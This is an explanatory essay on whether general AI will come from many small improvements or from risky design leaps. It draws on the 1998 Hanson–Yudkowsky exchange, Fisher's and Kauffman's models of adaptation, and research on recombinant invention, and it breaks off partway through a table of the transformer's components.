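# Small steps or risky leaps: how general AI might be built, and how fast

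## What are the two paths to general AI?

General AI is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they disagree about exactly what qualifies. Researchers also disagree about how it will be built. Some expect it to come from the incremental path, in which engineers make many small changes to existing systems, test each one against a working design, and keep those that help. Others think someone will have to take the high-variance path, which means trying large design changes. Most of these fail, but a few bring large improvements.

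Much of the interest in the question is about speed, but the path alone is not a safe guide to it. A long run of small gains ought to leave a trend that observers can follow, though the gains can come very fast. A single large change might arrive with little warning, perhaps from a laboratory that few people were watching, but a new design may also need years of work before it beats the old one.

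### How current systems work

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs loosely inspired by brains. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a strength, or weight. The network learns its rules instead of having people write them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes in training. In a network for images, the early layers might learn to detect edges, and deeper layers might learn to combine edges into faces.

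Most leading systems use the same type of network, the transformer. Its distinctive feature is attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the word being processed. A large language model is a very large transformer trained to predict text. A paradigm is a basic design and training method that a whole family of systems shares, and the current one is the large language model.

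Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model the exercise is always the same: given the text so far, predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The measure of how badly it does this is the pretraining loss. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that really came next at position $i$, its loss over $N$ tokens is

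$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. At one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the loss $L$ expressed on another scale, $e^L$, which gives 2 and 4 in these two cases.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and he wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss. OpenAI has published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same material from its own codebase, which was held out of training, so the figures are comparable across years. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster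 since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the loss alone doesn't show why a model improved. The same drop could come from one new idea, fifty small ones, or a bigger budget.

Post-training comes next. Developers refine the pretrained model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward for a good result or a penalty for a bad one. Sometimes people judge the results. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer.

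### A common unit for improvements

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). More compute generally produces a more capable model, so it is a convenient yardstick for capability. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used it to compare improvements measured in different ways, such as 10% greater accuracy on a mathematics test and 10% lower perplexity.

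The compute-equivalent gain measures how much an improvement helps a model by comparing it with an increase in training compute. If a model was trained with compute $C$, and the same design would have needed an estimated $C'$ to perform as well without the improvement as it does with it, the gain is $C'/C$. For example, if the improved model does as well as an unimproved one with five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

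Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to cheap additions that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to think step by step. Most had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. They took their numbers from other people's experiments and had limited confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 5 on one test also doesn't mean a model is five times better trained in general, because many of these additions help only with particular tasks. Still, the survey suggests that a small change to a working system can improve it a lot.

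A single number can also mislead, because the gain may depend on how much compute the developer uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function, $f(C)$, where training the new way with compute $C/f(C)$ matches training the old way with $C$. If $f$ grows as $C$ grows, the change is a scale-dependent improvement. They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design for language. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A laboratory that could run only the small experiment would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scales.

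### How large the change is, and who makes it

Gundlach and colleagues also give a clear example of the incremental path. They took a small transformer and swapped its components one at a time, including the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), the normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) and the positional encoding (which tells the model each word's position in the text). A model with any of these improvements is still a transformer. Most of the improvements had a gain below 2, and their combined gain was less than 10.

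AMI Labs, the startup of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is an example of the high-variance path. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn how the world works, and that he regards large language models as a dead end. His proposed design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. While a language model predicts the next word, a JEPA system compresses what it sees or reads into a more abstract form, without unnecessary detail, and makes its predictions in that form. If LeCun is right, no amount of tuning will turn a language model into general AI. AMI's investors may get little return on their money if he is wrong.

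AMI Labs is also an outside organisation, meaning a developer that is not one of the companies leading with the current design. Outside organisations include startups, university groups and new laboratories.

New designs often come from recombining parts or ideas of existing ones, and this can serve either path. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes two examples. The first combines language models with reinforcement learning, which has a long history of its own. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used reinforcement learning to beat specialised game-playing programs without studying human games. Leading developers now routinely apply it to language models that have already learned from human text, and much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from this combination. The second example is less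 tested. The startup Unreasonable Labs is trying to combine language models with the explicit symbolic reasoning that dominated AI fifty years ago, betting that language models alone will never invent anything truly new.

The decisive change could be a small improvement or a large leap, and either could come from a leading company or an outsider. People often assume that leading companies make only small improvements and that large leaps are all outsiders make.

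| | Small changes to a working design | Large change of design |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading company** | OpenAI's WebGPT: further training taught an existing language model to use a web browser | Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 |
| **Outside organisation** | Discovery Loop and Noeri: automated systems propose and test improvements one after another | AMI Labs is developing JEPA and world models |

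The transformer is the most important entry because the current paradigm is built on it, and it was a leap made inside a leading company, Google. But Google had more faith in reinforcement learning at the time, and according to Transformer, it was OpenAI that worked out how to scale the new design and sell it. The organisation that makes a leap may therefore not be the one that profits from it.

Noeri and Discovery Loop belong in the bottom-left cell, which people tend to forget. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, adjusts the instructions, tools and models used for a business task. According to its launch statement, a person must approve every change, much as programmers review each other's code. Discovery Loop, which former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean started with three colleagues in August 2026, uses AI agents to propose experiments, run them and plan the next ones. Dean says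 the agents have completed more than 5,000 cycles of improvement to models and infrastructure, Inc. Russia reported in December 2026. Google's parent company is an investor in Discovery Loop, so the company is only partly "outside".

### The 1998 exchange

The argument about step size began long before the transformer. In September 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list were debating the "singularity", the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name for the upheaval he expected from superhuman intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky was designing a program that would improve its own code, which he called a seed AI, and he expected it to advance in sudden bursts. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, doubted that it would.

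In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) argued that when people improve themselves and their societies, they try the easy, valuable improvements first. Such improvements are rare, he said, so growth comes mainly from many small ones that accumulate. He drew the same lesson from attempts to write AI programs. Yudkowsky (1998), replying under the same title, saw in the history of AI "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He named five wins, including neural networks and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that searched for better rules of thumb, some of which applied to its own rules.

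Two days later, Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most of AI's progress, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, which suggested to him that progress came from "lots of little insights" that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. He added that Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins.

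Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day, quoting a University of Rochester press release on the biologist H. Allen Orr's theory that species adapt through a few major mutations and many more minor ones. He also summarized the central idea of general relativity in two sentences and remarked that understanding it takes years. In his view, Lenat's later project Cyc, a huge collection of small pieces of common knowledge, had failed at all its major goals.

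The relativity example weakens Hanson's test, because the time it takes to master a field is a poor guide to how much each idea contributed to the field's progress. But Yudkowsky's list has the same weakness. A short, striking idea need not have achieved much, and of his five wins, only neural networks underlie today's leading systems. The evolutionary evidence was shaky too. In *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Hanson (1998) objected that Orr's paper assumed a sudden change in what the environment favoured, so it could not show that evolution moves in bursts. Adams (1998) replied in *Re: Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* that the support came from earlier measurements of genetic differences between species, which the model fitted well.

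By then Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less than they seemed to. Yudkowsky had granted that science contains many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones, and Hanson had never denied that big wins occur. They still disagreed about lumpiness, meaning how much of a field's total gain comes from a few large advances, and neither had a way to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues asked almost the same question in 2025, using compute-equivalent gain as the unit.

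A third participant, Clark (1998), asked in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. This may be the discussion's most durable point. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why the rate should rise so much (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998, *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*). Discovery Loop's automated cycles are an attempt to raise that rate.

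Late in the month the dispute narrowed. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, argued that the steps that mattered would be changes to an AI's fundamental architecture, because the gains from making its code more efficient soon run out. Hanson (1998), under the same title, thought this changed nothing, because programmers also have a list of ideas for new architectures and try the best ones first, so the remaining ideas get harder. They disagree about whether each success makes further progress easier faster than using up the best ideas makes it harder. Hanson and Yudkowsky later returned to this question in a book-length debate.

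### The situation in late 2026

Large language models lead the field, and there is little hard evidence that making them bigger will stop working soon. Investors are funding alternatives anyway. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs, research-first companies founded over two years, which raised a total of $23 billion. Some work with language models, but AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, a reinforcement-learning startup led by AlphaZero's David Silver, have each raised about $1 billion or more to build something else.

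## When does a small change beat a large one?

Biologists had a mathematical theory of step size long before Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it. It starts from the question of how likely a random change is to improve something that already works fairly well, and how much that likelihood depends on the size of the change.

### Fisher's geometric model

In *Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, a chapter of his 1930 book, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher treated an organism as a point in space. Each axis stands for one trait, such as leg length, and a single point O marks the ideal combination of traits. The organism sits at distance $z$ from O. A mutation moves it a distance $r$ in a random direction, and helps if the organism ends up nearer to O.

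With three traits, all the better positions lie inside a sphere centered on O, and the organism is on its surface. A tiny step has an almost even chance of landing inside, because the surface looks flat from close up. A step longer than the sphere's diameter can't land inside.

Real organisms have many more traits, and this makes large steps much riskier. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the step and the direction pointing straight away from O. The square of the new distance from O is

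$$z^2 + r^2 + 2zr\cos\theta$$

so the step helps only if $\cos\theta$ is below $-r/2z$. For a random direction in $n$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ is large it roughly follows a bell curve, which gives

$$P(\text{step helps}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $x$.

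For an organism with 100 traits at a distance of 1 from O, a step of 0.1 helps about 31% of the time, and a step of 0.4 only about 2%. With so many traits, nearly every random direction is almost sideways, and a sideways step always ends farther from O. The odds also depend on how well adapted the organism already is. At a distance of 4, a step of 0.4 helps 31% of the time.

Fisher compared this to a microscope in focus. Moving, twisting and reshaping all the lenses a lot will almost never sharpen the image, but changes far smaller than any the maker would bother with have a nearly even chance of doing so. A large language model is a bit like the microscope because its layers, optimizer, data and training schedule already suit each other, so any large random change would disrupt many of them at once.

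### Why the smallest steps don't win

Fisher concluded that adaptation must consist of small changes, but in 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them. Large helpful mutations are more likely to survive this stage. Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* gives Kimura's correction as a product of three factors: how often mutations of a given size occur, how likely they are to help, and a chance of lasting that is proportional to size. If all sizes are equally common in the example above, steps of about 0.15 contribute most, even though they help only 23% of the time. Steps of 0.01 help 48% of the time but contribute about a seventh as much.

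An engineer doesn't lose good ideas in quite this way, but each experiment uses resources, and a tiny gain may not justify them or stand out from the noise between training runs. If every trial uses the same resources and the aim is the largest average gain per trial, the best step in Fisher's model is about 0.12, which succeeds 27% of the time. Steps of 0.01 and 0.4 both yield less than a fifth as much, the first because its gains are so small and the second because it nearly always fails.

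Kimura looked at single steps, but the biologist H. Allen Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, followed the whole series of steps towards the ideal, using simulated organisms with 25 traits. Each successful mutation brings the organism closer to the ideal, so later ones tend to be smaller. Over thousands of successful mutations, the sizes had a nearly exponential distribution, with a few large steps and many small ones. This held when mutations of all sizes were equally common, and also when small mutations were more common than large ones, provided the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance.

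Yudkowsky had quoted this theory from a press release to argue against Hanson, but it partly supports both of them. In an exponential distribution, the largest fifth of the steps make up about half of the total length, so the big ones matter. But the largest 1% make up less than 6%. If AI progress looked like this, a short list of the biggest insights would leave out most of what happened, as Hanson thought.

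When only a few steps are needed, though, a single step can supply much of the total gain. In *The Population Genetics of Adaptation*, Orr (2002) modelled changes to a DNA sequence, which has a limited number of neighbouring versions. Adaptation that started from the 50th-best version available took only about three steps on average to reach a version that no single mutation could improve. On average, the first step supplied at least 30% of the total gain and the largest step at least half. How evenly the gain is spread across steps therefore depends partly on how many steps remain, and nobody knows that number for general AI.

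Orr's steps shrink because the ideal stays fixed. Maxwell and Sober (2023) point out in *Gradualism, Natural Selection, and the Randomness of Mutation* that the argument for ever smaller steps fails if the ideal shifts substantially along the way. In AI the ideal probably does shift, because chips, data and budgets keep changing. A design can be close to the best available for a small training run but far from it for a large one, as with the LSTM, which falls further behind the transformer as training runs get larger.

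Each time the ideal shifts, large steps become worthwhile again for a while. This would also produce something like the pattern Yudkowsky described in 1998, in which a breakthrough leads to a series of big wins, followed by slow optimization until the next breakthrough.

### Getting stuck on a local peak

Fisher's model has only one peak, so a series of small steps will always get closer to it. Designs whose parts interact can have many peaks. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, found that even Fisher's model can have many peaks if only a limited set of mutations is available. Two mutations may each help on their own but overshoot the ideal together. An organism with one of them is stuck, because adding the other makes it worse. The number of peaks where it can get stuck grows exponentially with the number of available mutations.

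The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a standard way to study this question, the NK model. A design has $N$ parts, each of which comes in two versions. Each part's contribution to the design's quality depends on its own version and on the versions of $K$ other parts. If $K$ is zero, a designer who picks the better version of each part separately will reach the single best design. If $K$ is $N-1$, every part affects every other, and changing one part produces a design whose quality is unrelated to the old one's.

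In *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, Kauffman and Levin (1987) worked out this second, extreme case. A design is a local optimum if it beats all $N$ designs that differ from it in one part. Since quality is random, the chance of this is $1/(N+1)$, and there are $2^N$ designs, so the expected number of local optima is

$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}$$

With only 20 parts, that is about 50,000. A designer who changes one part at a time and keeps every improvement gets stuck after about four improvements, while one who always picks the best single change gets stuck after fewer than two on average.

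Most real problems lie between the extremes, and similar designs tend to perform similarly. Kauffman and Levin compared this to walking in the Alps, where the altitude is almost the same one metre away but could be anything fifty kilometres away. A designer can therefore escape any local peak with a long jump, which means changing so many parts at once that the old design's quality no longer predicts the new one's.

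The cost of long jumps is waiting. Suppose half of all possible designs are better than the current one. It takes two tries on average to find one of them. The new design will on average lie halfway between the old one and the top of the ranking, so only a quarter of designs beat it, and the next success takes about four tries. After that it takes eight. The number of improvements $S$ after $G$ tries is roughly

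$$S = \log_2 G$$

or 10 improvements in a thousand tries and 20 in a million. This is slightly optimistic, because it uses the average position at every step and ignores the variation around it. The exact calculation gives between six and seven improvements in a thousand tries. When Kauffman and Levin tested long jumps on the travelling salesman problem, looking for a short route through 100 cities, improvements came at about 0.8 times the rate their formula predicts. Either way, someone who relies only on leaps makes quick progress at first and then almost none.

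Medium steps worked better than single changes or long jumps in simulations where similar designs had similar quality. Single changes brought fast progress that stalled after about 60 steps, while two or three changes at once kept producing improvements. Four at once was slower, and long jumps were slower still, because they made no use of the fact that designs close to the current one were likely to be good too.

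Kauffman and Levin concluded that an efficient search should make large changes at first and small ones later. Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (1998), in *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, reached the same conclusion about companies that pay for each attempt. A company with a poor or average technology should try very different ones, while a company that has already found several improvements should try technologies similar to its own.

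*Dealing with complexity* (2015) simulated problem solvers who either tried to improve a whole system from the start or brought its parts into the search gradually. The gradual approach could give a clearly better final result, and adding large chunks of the system early did no harm. But under time pressure the advantage could disappear, so a laboratory in a race might have reason to attempt a complete redesign that it would otherwise put off.

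A developer can't use this theory to work out which hill it is on. LeCun thinks large language models are on a low one, and if he is right, the theory supports his decision to look elsewhere. A developer that thinks the current paradigm can still improve a lot can use the same theory to justify small changes.

### When only the best result counts

Many organisations are trying to build general AI, and only one has to succeed for it to exist. A strategy that is worse on average for a single searcher can therefore be better for the field as a whole.

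March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished between exploring new possibilities and exploiting old certainties. In March's model of competition, variance matters more as the number of competitors rises, because finishing first among many usually takes an extreme result. Suppose a company has one rival and each company's result follows a standard normal distribution. If the company raises its average by 0.5, it wins 64% of the time. If it doubles its standard deviation instead, it still wins only 50% of the time. Against 100 such rivals, it finishes first about 3% of the time with the higher average and about 11% with the larger standard deviation.

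The same reasoning applies to groups. If $N$ organisations have independent, normally distributed results with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected best result is

$$\mu + \sigma E_N$$

where $E_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. It is about 1.16 for 5 draws and 2.04 for 30.

If the results of five leading companies have a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.3, their expected best result is about 1.35. If thirty outside organisations have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, a typical one does much worse than any leader, but their expected best is about 2.04. With a spread of 0.5, the outsiders' expected best would be only about 1.02, and they would need a spread of about 0.66 to match the leaders.

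Adding outsiders helps less than increasing the spread. Sixty outsiders with a spread of 1 would have an expected best of only about 2.3. With a spread of 0.5, it would take about 175 outsiders to match the five leaders.

These figures assume that the outsiders' bets are independent. If they all rely on the same premise, such as the idea that general AI needs a body, they will tend to succeed or fail together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of their results. Each result then has a part that all the outsiders share and a part of its own, and having many outsiders only helps with the second part. The expected best becomes

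$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_N$$

The table compares 30 outsiders with the same five leaders, whose results remain independent.

| Spread of the outsiders | Correlation between them | Expected best outsider | Chance that the best outsider beats the best leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.04 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.44 | about 55% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.02 | about 36% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.02 | 15% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 30 outsiders can be expected to do about as well as the best of eight independent ones. A correlation of 0.75 lowers the expected best result as much as halving the spread does, but it leaves the outsiders a much better chance of winning. Because they share a premise, nearly all of them fail if it is wrong, and several may overtake the leaders at once if it is right.

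The numbers are invented, and real results may not follow a bell curve. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the failures, which matters a great deal to the people paying and affects which companies will take such risks. But it does show that a low success rate among outsiders is weak evidence against the high-variance path, because twenty-nine failures and one large success would be an excellent result for the field.

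### How engineers differ from evolution

Fisher's mutations are random, but engineers have some foresight, and even a little makes large steps much more likely to succeed. In the example with 100 traits, a random direction is on average at right angles to the ideal one. If a designer does only slightly better, averaging about 78 degrees from the ideal, the step of 0.4 succeeds about half the time, up from 2%. The step of 0.1 succeeds about 93% of the time, but its gains are smaller, so the two sizes yield about the same average gain per trial. Whether leaps make sense therefore depends heavily on how good researchers' theories are.

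Engineers may also be better than natural selection at choosing between improvements. In Orr's 2002 model, natural selection falls exactly halfway between choosing the best available improvement and picking one at random. If an organism has the 50th-best version of a gene, selection replaces it, on average, with the 13th-best. A designer who could rank all the options would go straight to the best one. On a rugged landscape, though, this greedy strategy gets stuck soonest.

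Unlike evolution, engineers can also accept a temporary loss. If an improvement needs two mutations and each is harmful alone, it takes on the order of $1/\mu^2$ generations to evolve, where $\mu$ is now the mutation rate at a single position in the DNA. This rate is about one in a billion, so in most species the improvement will effectively never appear. A research team can make both changes at once, or spend years on a design that doesn't work yet because it expects the missing part to arrive.

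Small changes have an advantage when they cost less to try. Suppose a budget covers either 100 small trials or five large ones. In Fisher's example, 100 blind steps of 0.1 would produce roughly 30 successes, while five blind steps of 0.4 would have an 11% chance of producing even one. In AI, however, an experiment's cost depends mostly on the size of the model, not on how unusual the idea is. Researchers can test a radical design cheaply on a small model, though they may miss an improvement that appears only in larger models.

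A failed leap can also be useful. In Kauffman and Levin's long-jump model, a failure shows only that one particular design is bad, but in practice it often provides information about similar designs too. *Searching in the dark*, a study of how people search unfamiliar territory, quotes the economist Martin Weitzman's suggestion that it may be better to open a box whose contents are highly correlated with those of other boxes, because the searcher also learns about the others. Such correlation is a drawback when 30 laboratories attempt leaps at the same time, but an advantage when each laboratory can learn from the previous one's failure. They lose that advantage if companies keep their failures secret.

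### Is there a path from carriage to aeroplane?

Some people who expect a new paradigm think this picture misrepresents invention. Evolution can change one letter of DNA at a time, and training changes a neural network's weights by tiny amounts. In both cases, a chain of working intermediates connects the start to the finish. But nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually modifying carriages, because the intermediates would have been useless. On this view, invention is a discrete search with no continuous path between designs, and small changes to a language model may never lead to general AI, however many are made.

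Discreteness alone doesn't show this, because DNA and all the designs in Kauffman and Levin's theory are discrete too. It depends on whether there are useful intermediates, and the carriage is the wrong place to look for them. Early aeroplane builders worked from kites, gliders and light engines, each of which had already improved through many small changes. Joining them was a large step, but it started from parts that worked.

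The argument is more convincing as a warning about where to look. The best technology for a job often doesn't develop from the one it replaces. Centuries of improvements to horse-drawn transport contributed little to the car's engine. If general AI has a similar history, someone who watches only the leading language models could completely miss the technology it develops from.

Even so, a design that isn't derived from its predecessor need not perform much better. Early cars were only a little better than horses for getting around. This is probably because new designs tend to start out worse than old ones, and most people switch as soon as the new design is slightly ahead.

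## What does recombining existing designs add?

Recombining existing designs is hard to classify as either a small step or a large one. When early aeroplane builders put engines on gliders, both parts already worked, but nobody had tested them together.

Suppose two working machines have ten parts each. Each machine contains 45 pairs of parts, which its makers have already got to work together. Joining the machines creates 100 new pairs, any of which could cause trouble. Redesigning all 20 parts from scratch would leave all 190 pairs untested. If the joined machines connect only at a shaft or a plug, even fewer pairs could cause trouble, because the parts in most of the new pairs never affect each other.

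Neural networks are unusually easy to join. Most layers take in lists of numbers of a fixed length and produce lists of the same length, so an engineer can often swap one kind of layer for another. Training then adjusts the weights on both sides of the join until the parts work together, whereas a mechanical engineer has to do that fitting by hand.

### Why testing becomes the limit

With 20 components, a designer can make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. With 40, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. A laboratory that can run 200 experiments could try every pair from 20 components, but only about 2% of the triples from 40. Each combination also needs several trials, because the designer has to choose the order, proportions and settings of the parts.

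Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, found a similar abundance in US patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, and 77% of the patents have at least two codes. About 60% of new patents had a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share hardly changed in two centuries. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but new combinations kept appearing as fast as before.

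*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites another count, in which the share of patents with new combinations rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. Both counts suggest that most invention is recombination, but neither measures how much the inventions achieved. There are about 161,000 codes, so even a minor variant can easily have a new combination of them.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modeled economic growth as the result of recombining existing ideas. Inventors in the model work like plant breeders who cross existing varieties, and each success can be used in later crosses. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, gives an example. Researchers who start with 100 ideas can make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of these are any good, they gain 49 ideas, which create 6,076 untried pairs. Growth looks modest for several rounds, but after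 six there are 153 million new pairs to test.

If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year. Progress depends on the supply of ideas, and accelerates, until there are more ideas than people can afford to test. After that, it depends on how many tests they can pay for. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than the capacity to think of them.

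If AI research is already past that point, a machine that only suggests more combinations would speed it up very little. Systems that also write and test the programs they recombine could help more, at least where the tests take few resources.

### Which combinations are worth testing?

Nobody can test every combination, so it matters whether some kinds are more likely to succeed than others. In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) studied this with patent data, treating the patent office's subclasses as components and citations from later patents as a measure of usefulness. Fleming estimated both the average number of citations and how widely citation counts varied.

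New combinations were less useful on average but varied more, so they produced more of both the failures and the breakthroughs, making them a small-scale example of the high-variance path. Familiar components made an invention more useful on average, as Fleming expected. He also expected them to make the outcome more predictable, but heavy reuse of a component was eventually associated with more variation. AcaWiki's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, a summary of the study, concludes that the most effective inventions may be very new combinations of familiar, frequently used components.

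Science shows a similar pattern. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million research papers. For each paper, the study checked whether each pair of journals in the references occurred more or less often than it would if citations were shuffled at random. The median pair showed how conventional the paper was overall, and the most unusual tenth of pairs showed whether it also contained unusual combinations. A paper counted as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

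| Hits per 100 papers | Few or no unusual pairings | Some unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional overall | 2.05 | 5.33 |
| More conventional overall | 5.82 | 9.11 |

Papers that added a few unusual pairings to a very conventional base were hits nearly twice as often as the average paper. Papers were most likely to be hits when their conventionality was between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Teams of three or more included unusual pairings in 49.7% of their papers, compared with 36.1% for single authors, but the teams' papers were no less conventional overall.

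Presentation may explain some of this. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton used accepted geometry to present his laws of gravitation, although his new calculus had been important in developing them. A paper with familiar references may also be easier for other researchers to find and cite. But the result fits Fleming's, even though the two studies used different records and measures of success.

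Combining ideas from distant fields doesn't reliably produce breakthroughs either. *The double-edged sword of recombination* describes opposing arguments that people who stay within a narrow field may get locked into its habits, and that people who don't know a field deeply may not notice where a breakthrough is possible. In the patents studied, true novelty was associated with greater depth in a subject, according to *Breakthroughs need in-depth knowledge, not just cross-collaboration* (2015), a University of Toronto news report. Only 1% of the patents were both novel and economically useful, but these had the greatest long-term effect on later inventions.

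### Building up from simple parts

Patents and papers show which combinations did well, but not what would have happened if the ingredients had been missing. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, could test that. Their program began with a single logic gate, NAND, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step it randomly wired together two to twelve existing circuits. If the result met one of a list of needs better than any existing circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

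The needs ranged from simple ones, such as reversing a signal, to adding two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit for that addition has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so it could behave in more than $10^{177{,}000}$ possible ways. Wiring parts together at random would almost never produce the right one. But when Arthur and Polak kept only the needs that were useful for addition, the program built a working eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps.

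The program managed this only because it was also rewarded for useful intermediate circuits that met easier needs. One of these was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the list of needs, the program couldn't build even a two-bit adder in a million steps. With a broad list of needs, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to build a four-bit adder. With a narrow list, the program reached the target sooner but built a smaller library of other circuits.

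Progress was also uneven. Most circuits were of little use as components, but a few key ones quickly led to many others. After the program found a circuit for OR (which outputs 1 if either input is 1), it soon found larger versions. The program used the same blind procedure during the long waits and the bursts, so a burst of inventions may mean only that the inventors found a missing part, not that they got better.

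The model worked best when complicated circuits could be made by repeating simpler ones. When Arthur and Polak made random functions the goal instead, it often failed. Nobody knows how far general AI, like addition, can be built up from simpler parts. Many steps towards it have had uses of their own, such as translation and image recognition, so developers benefited from building parts that others could reuse.

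### Steady growth from an explosion of combinations

If combinations multiply so quickly, it is odd that technology and living standards don't improve explosively. Weitzman's answer was that testing them takes resources. Jones suggests that better combinations also become much harder to find.

Jones treats each combination of ingredients as a recipe whose quality is a random draw. With $N$ ingredients, each either in or out, there are $K = 2^N$ recipes. After $K$ draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution. How much the best recipe improves depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly very good recipes become rare. In a thin-tailed distribution they become rare very fast. One example is the exponential distribution, where the chance that a recipe is better than $x$ is $e^{-\theta x}$. The best of $K$ recipes then has a quality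 of about

$$Z_K \approx \frac{\ln K}{\theta} = \frac{N \ln 2}{\theta}$$

Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and the best is about 14 times as good as the average one. Forty ingredients give about a trillion, and the best is about 28 times as good. Doubling the ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the quality of the best, because improvements get harder to find. So if the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, quality does too.

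This requires people to evaluate an exploding number of recipes, which they can't do if every evaluation costs money. If the total number of recipes tested doubles every year, the best recipe improves by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* suggests that Jones's model describes inventors who can dismiss bad combinations at almost no cost and spend money only on promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly said of his own work that useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind.

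Just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe, so even a very capable AI system couldn't test every combination. Good judgment about which ones to skip is therefore more useful than the ability to run extra tests.

The shape of the tail also affects lumpiness. Jones compares the thin-tailed case with an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, which used a Pareto distribution, where extremely good recipes are much more common. In one such distribution, quadrupling the number of tests would double the quality of the best recipe. In the exponential case, going from one million tests to four million would raise that quality by only about 10%. Successful ideas are large in Kortum's model, so a constant number each year is enough for steady growth, while the smaller ideas in Jones's model must arrive in increasing numbers to sustain it.

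Jones finds that the annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which supports the second model. This evidence is indirect because changes in patent law and academic careers also affect the numbers. It also covers the whole economy, and a single field such as AI could have a fatter tail.

### What was new in the transformer

The transformer is a good test case because its parts are well documented. It began as a translation system, and nearly every part had been used before.

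| Ingredient | What it does | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | One half reads the original text and the other writes the translation | Recurrent translation systems, 2014 |
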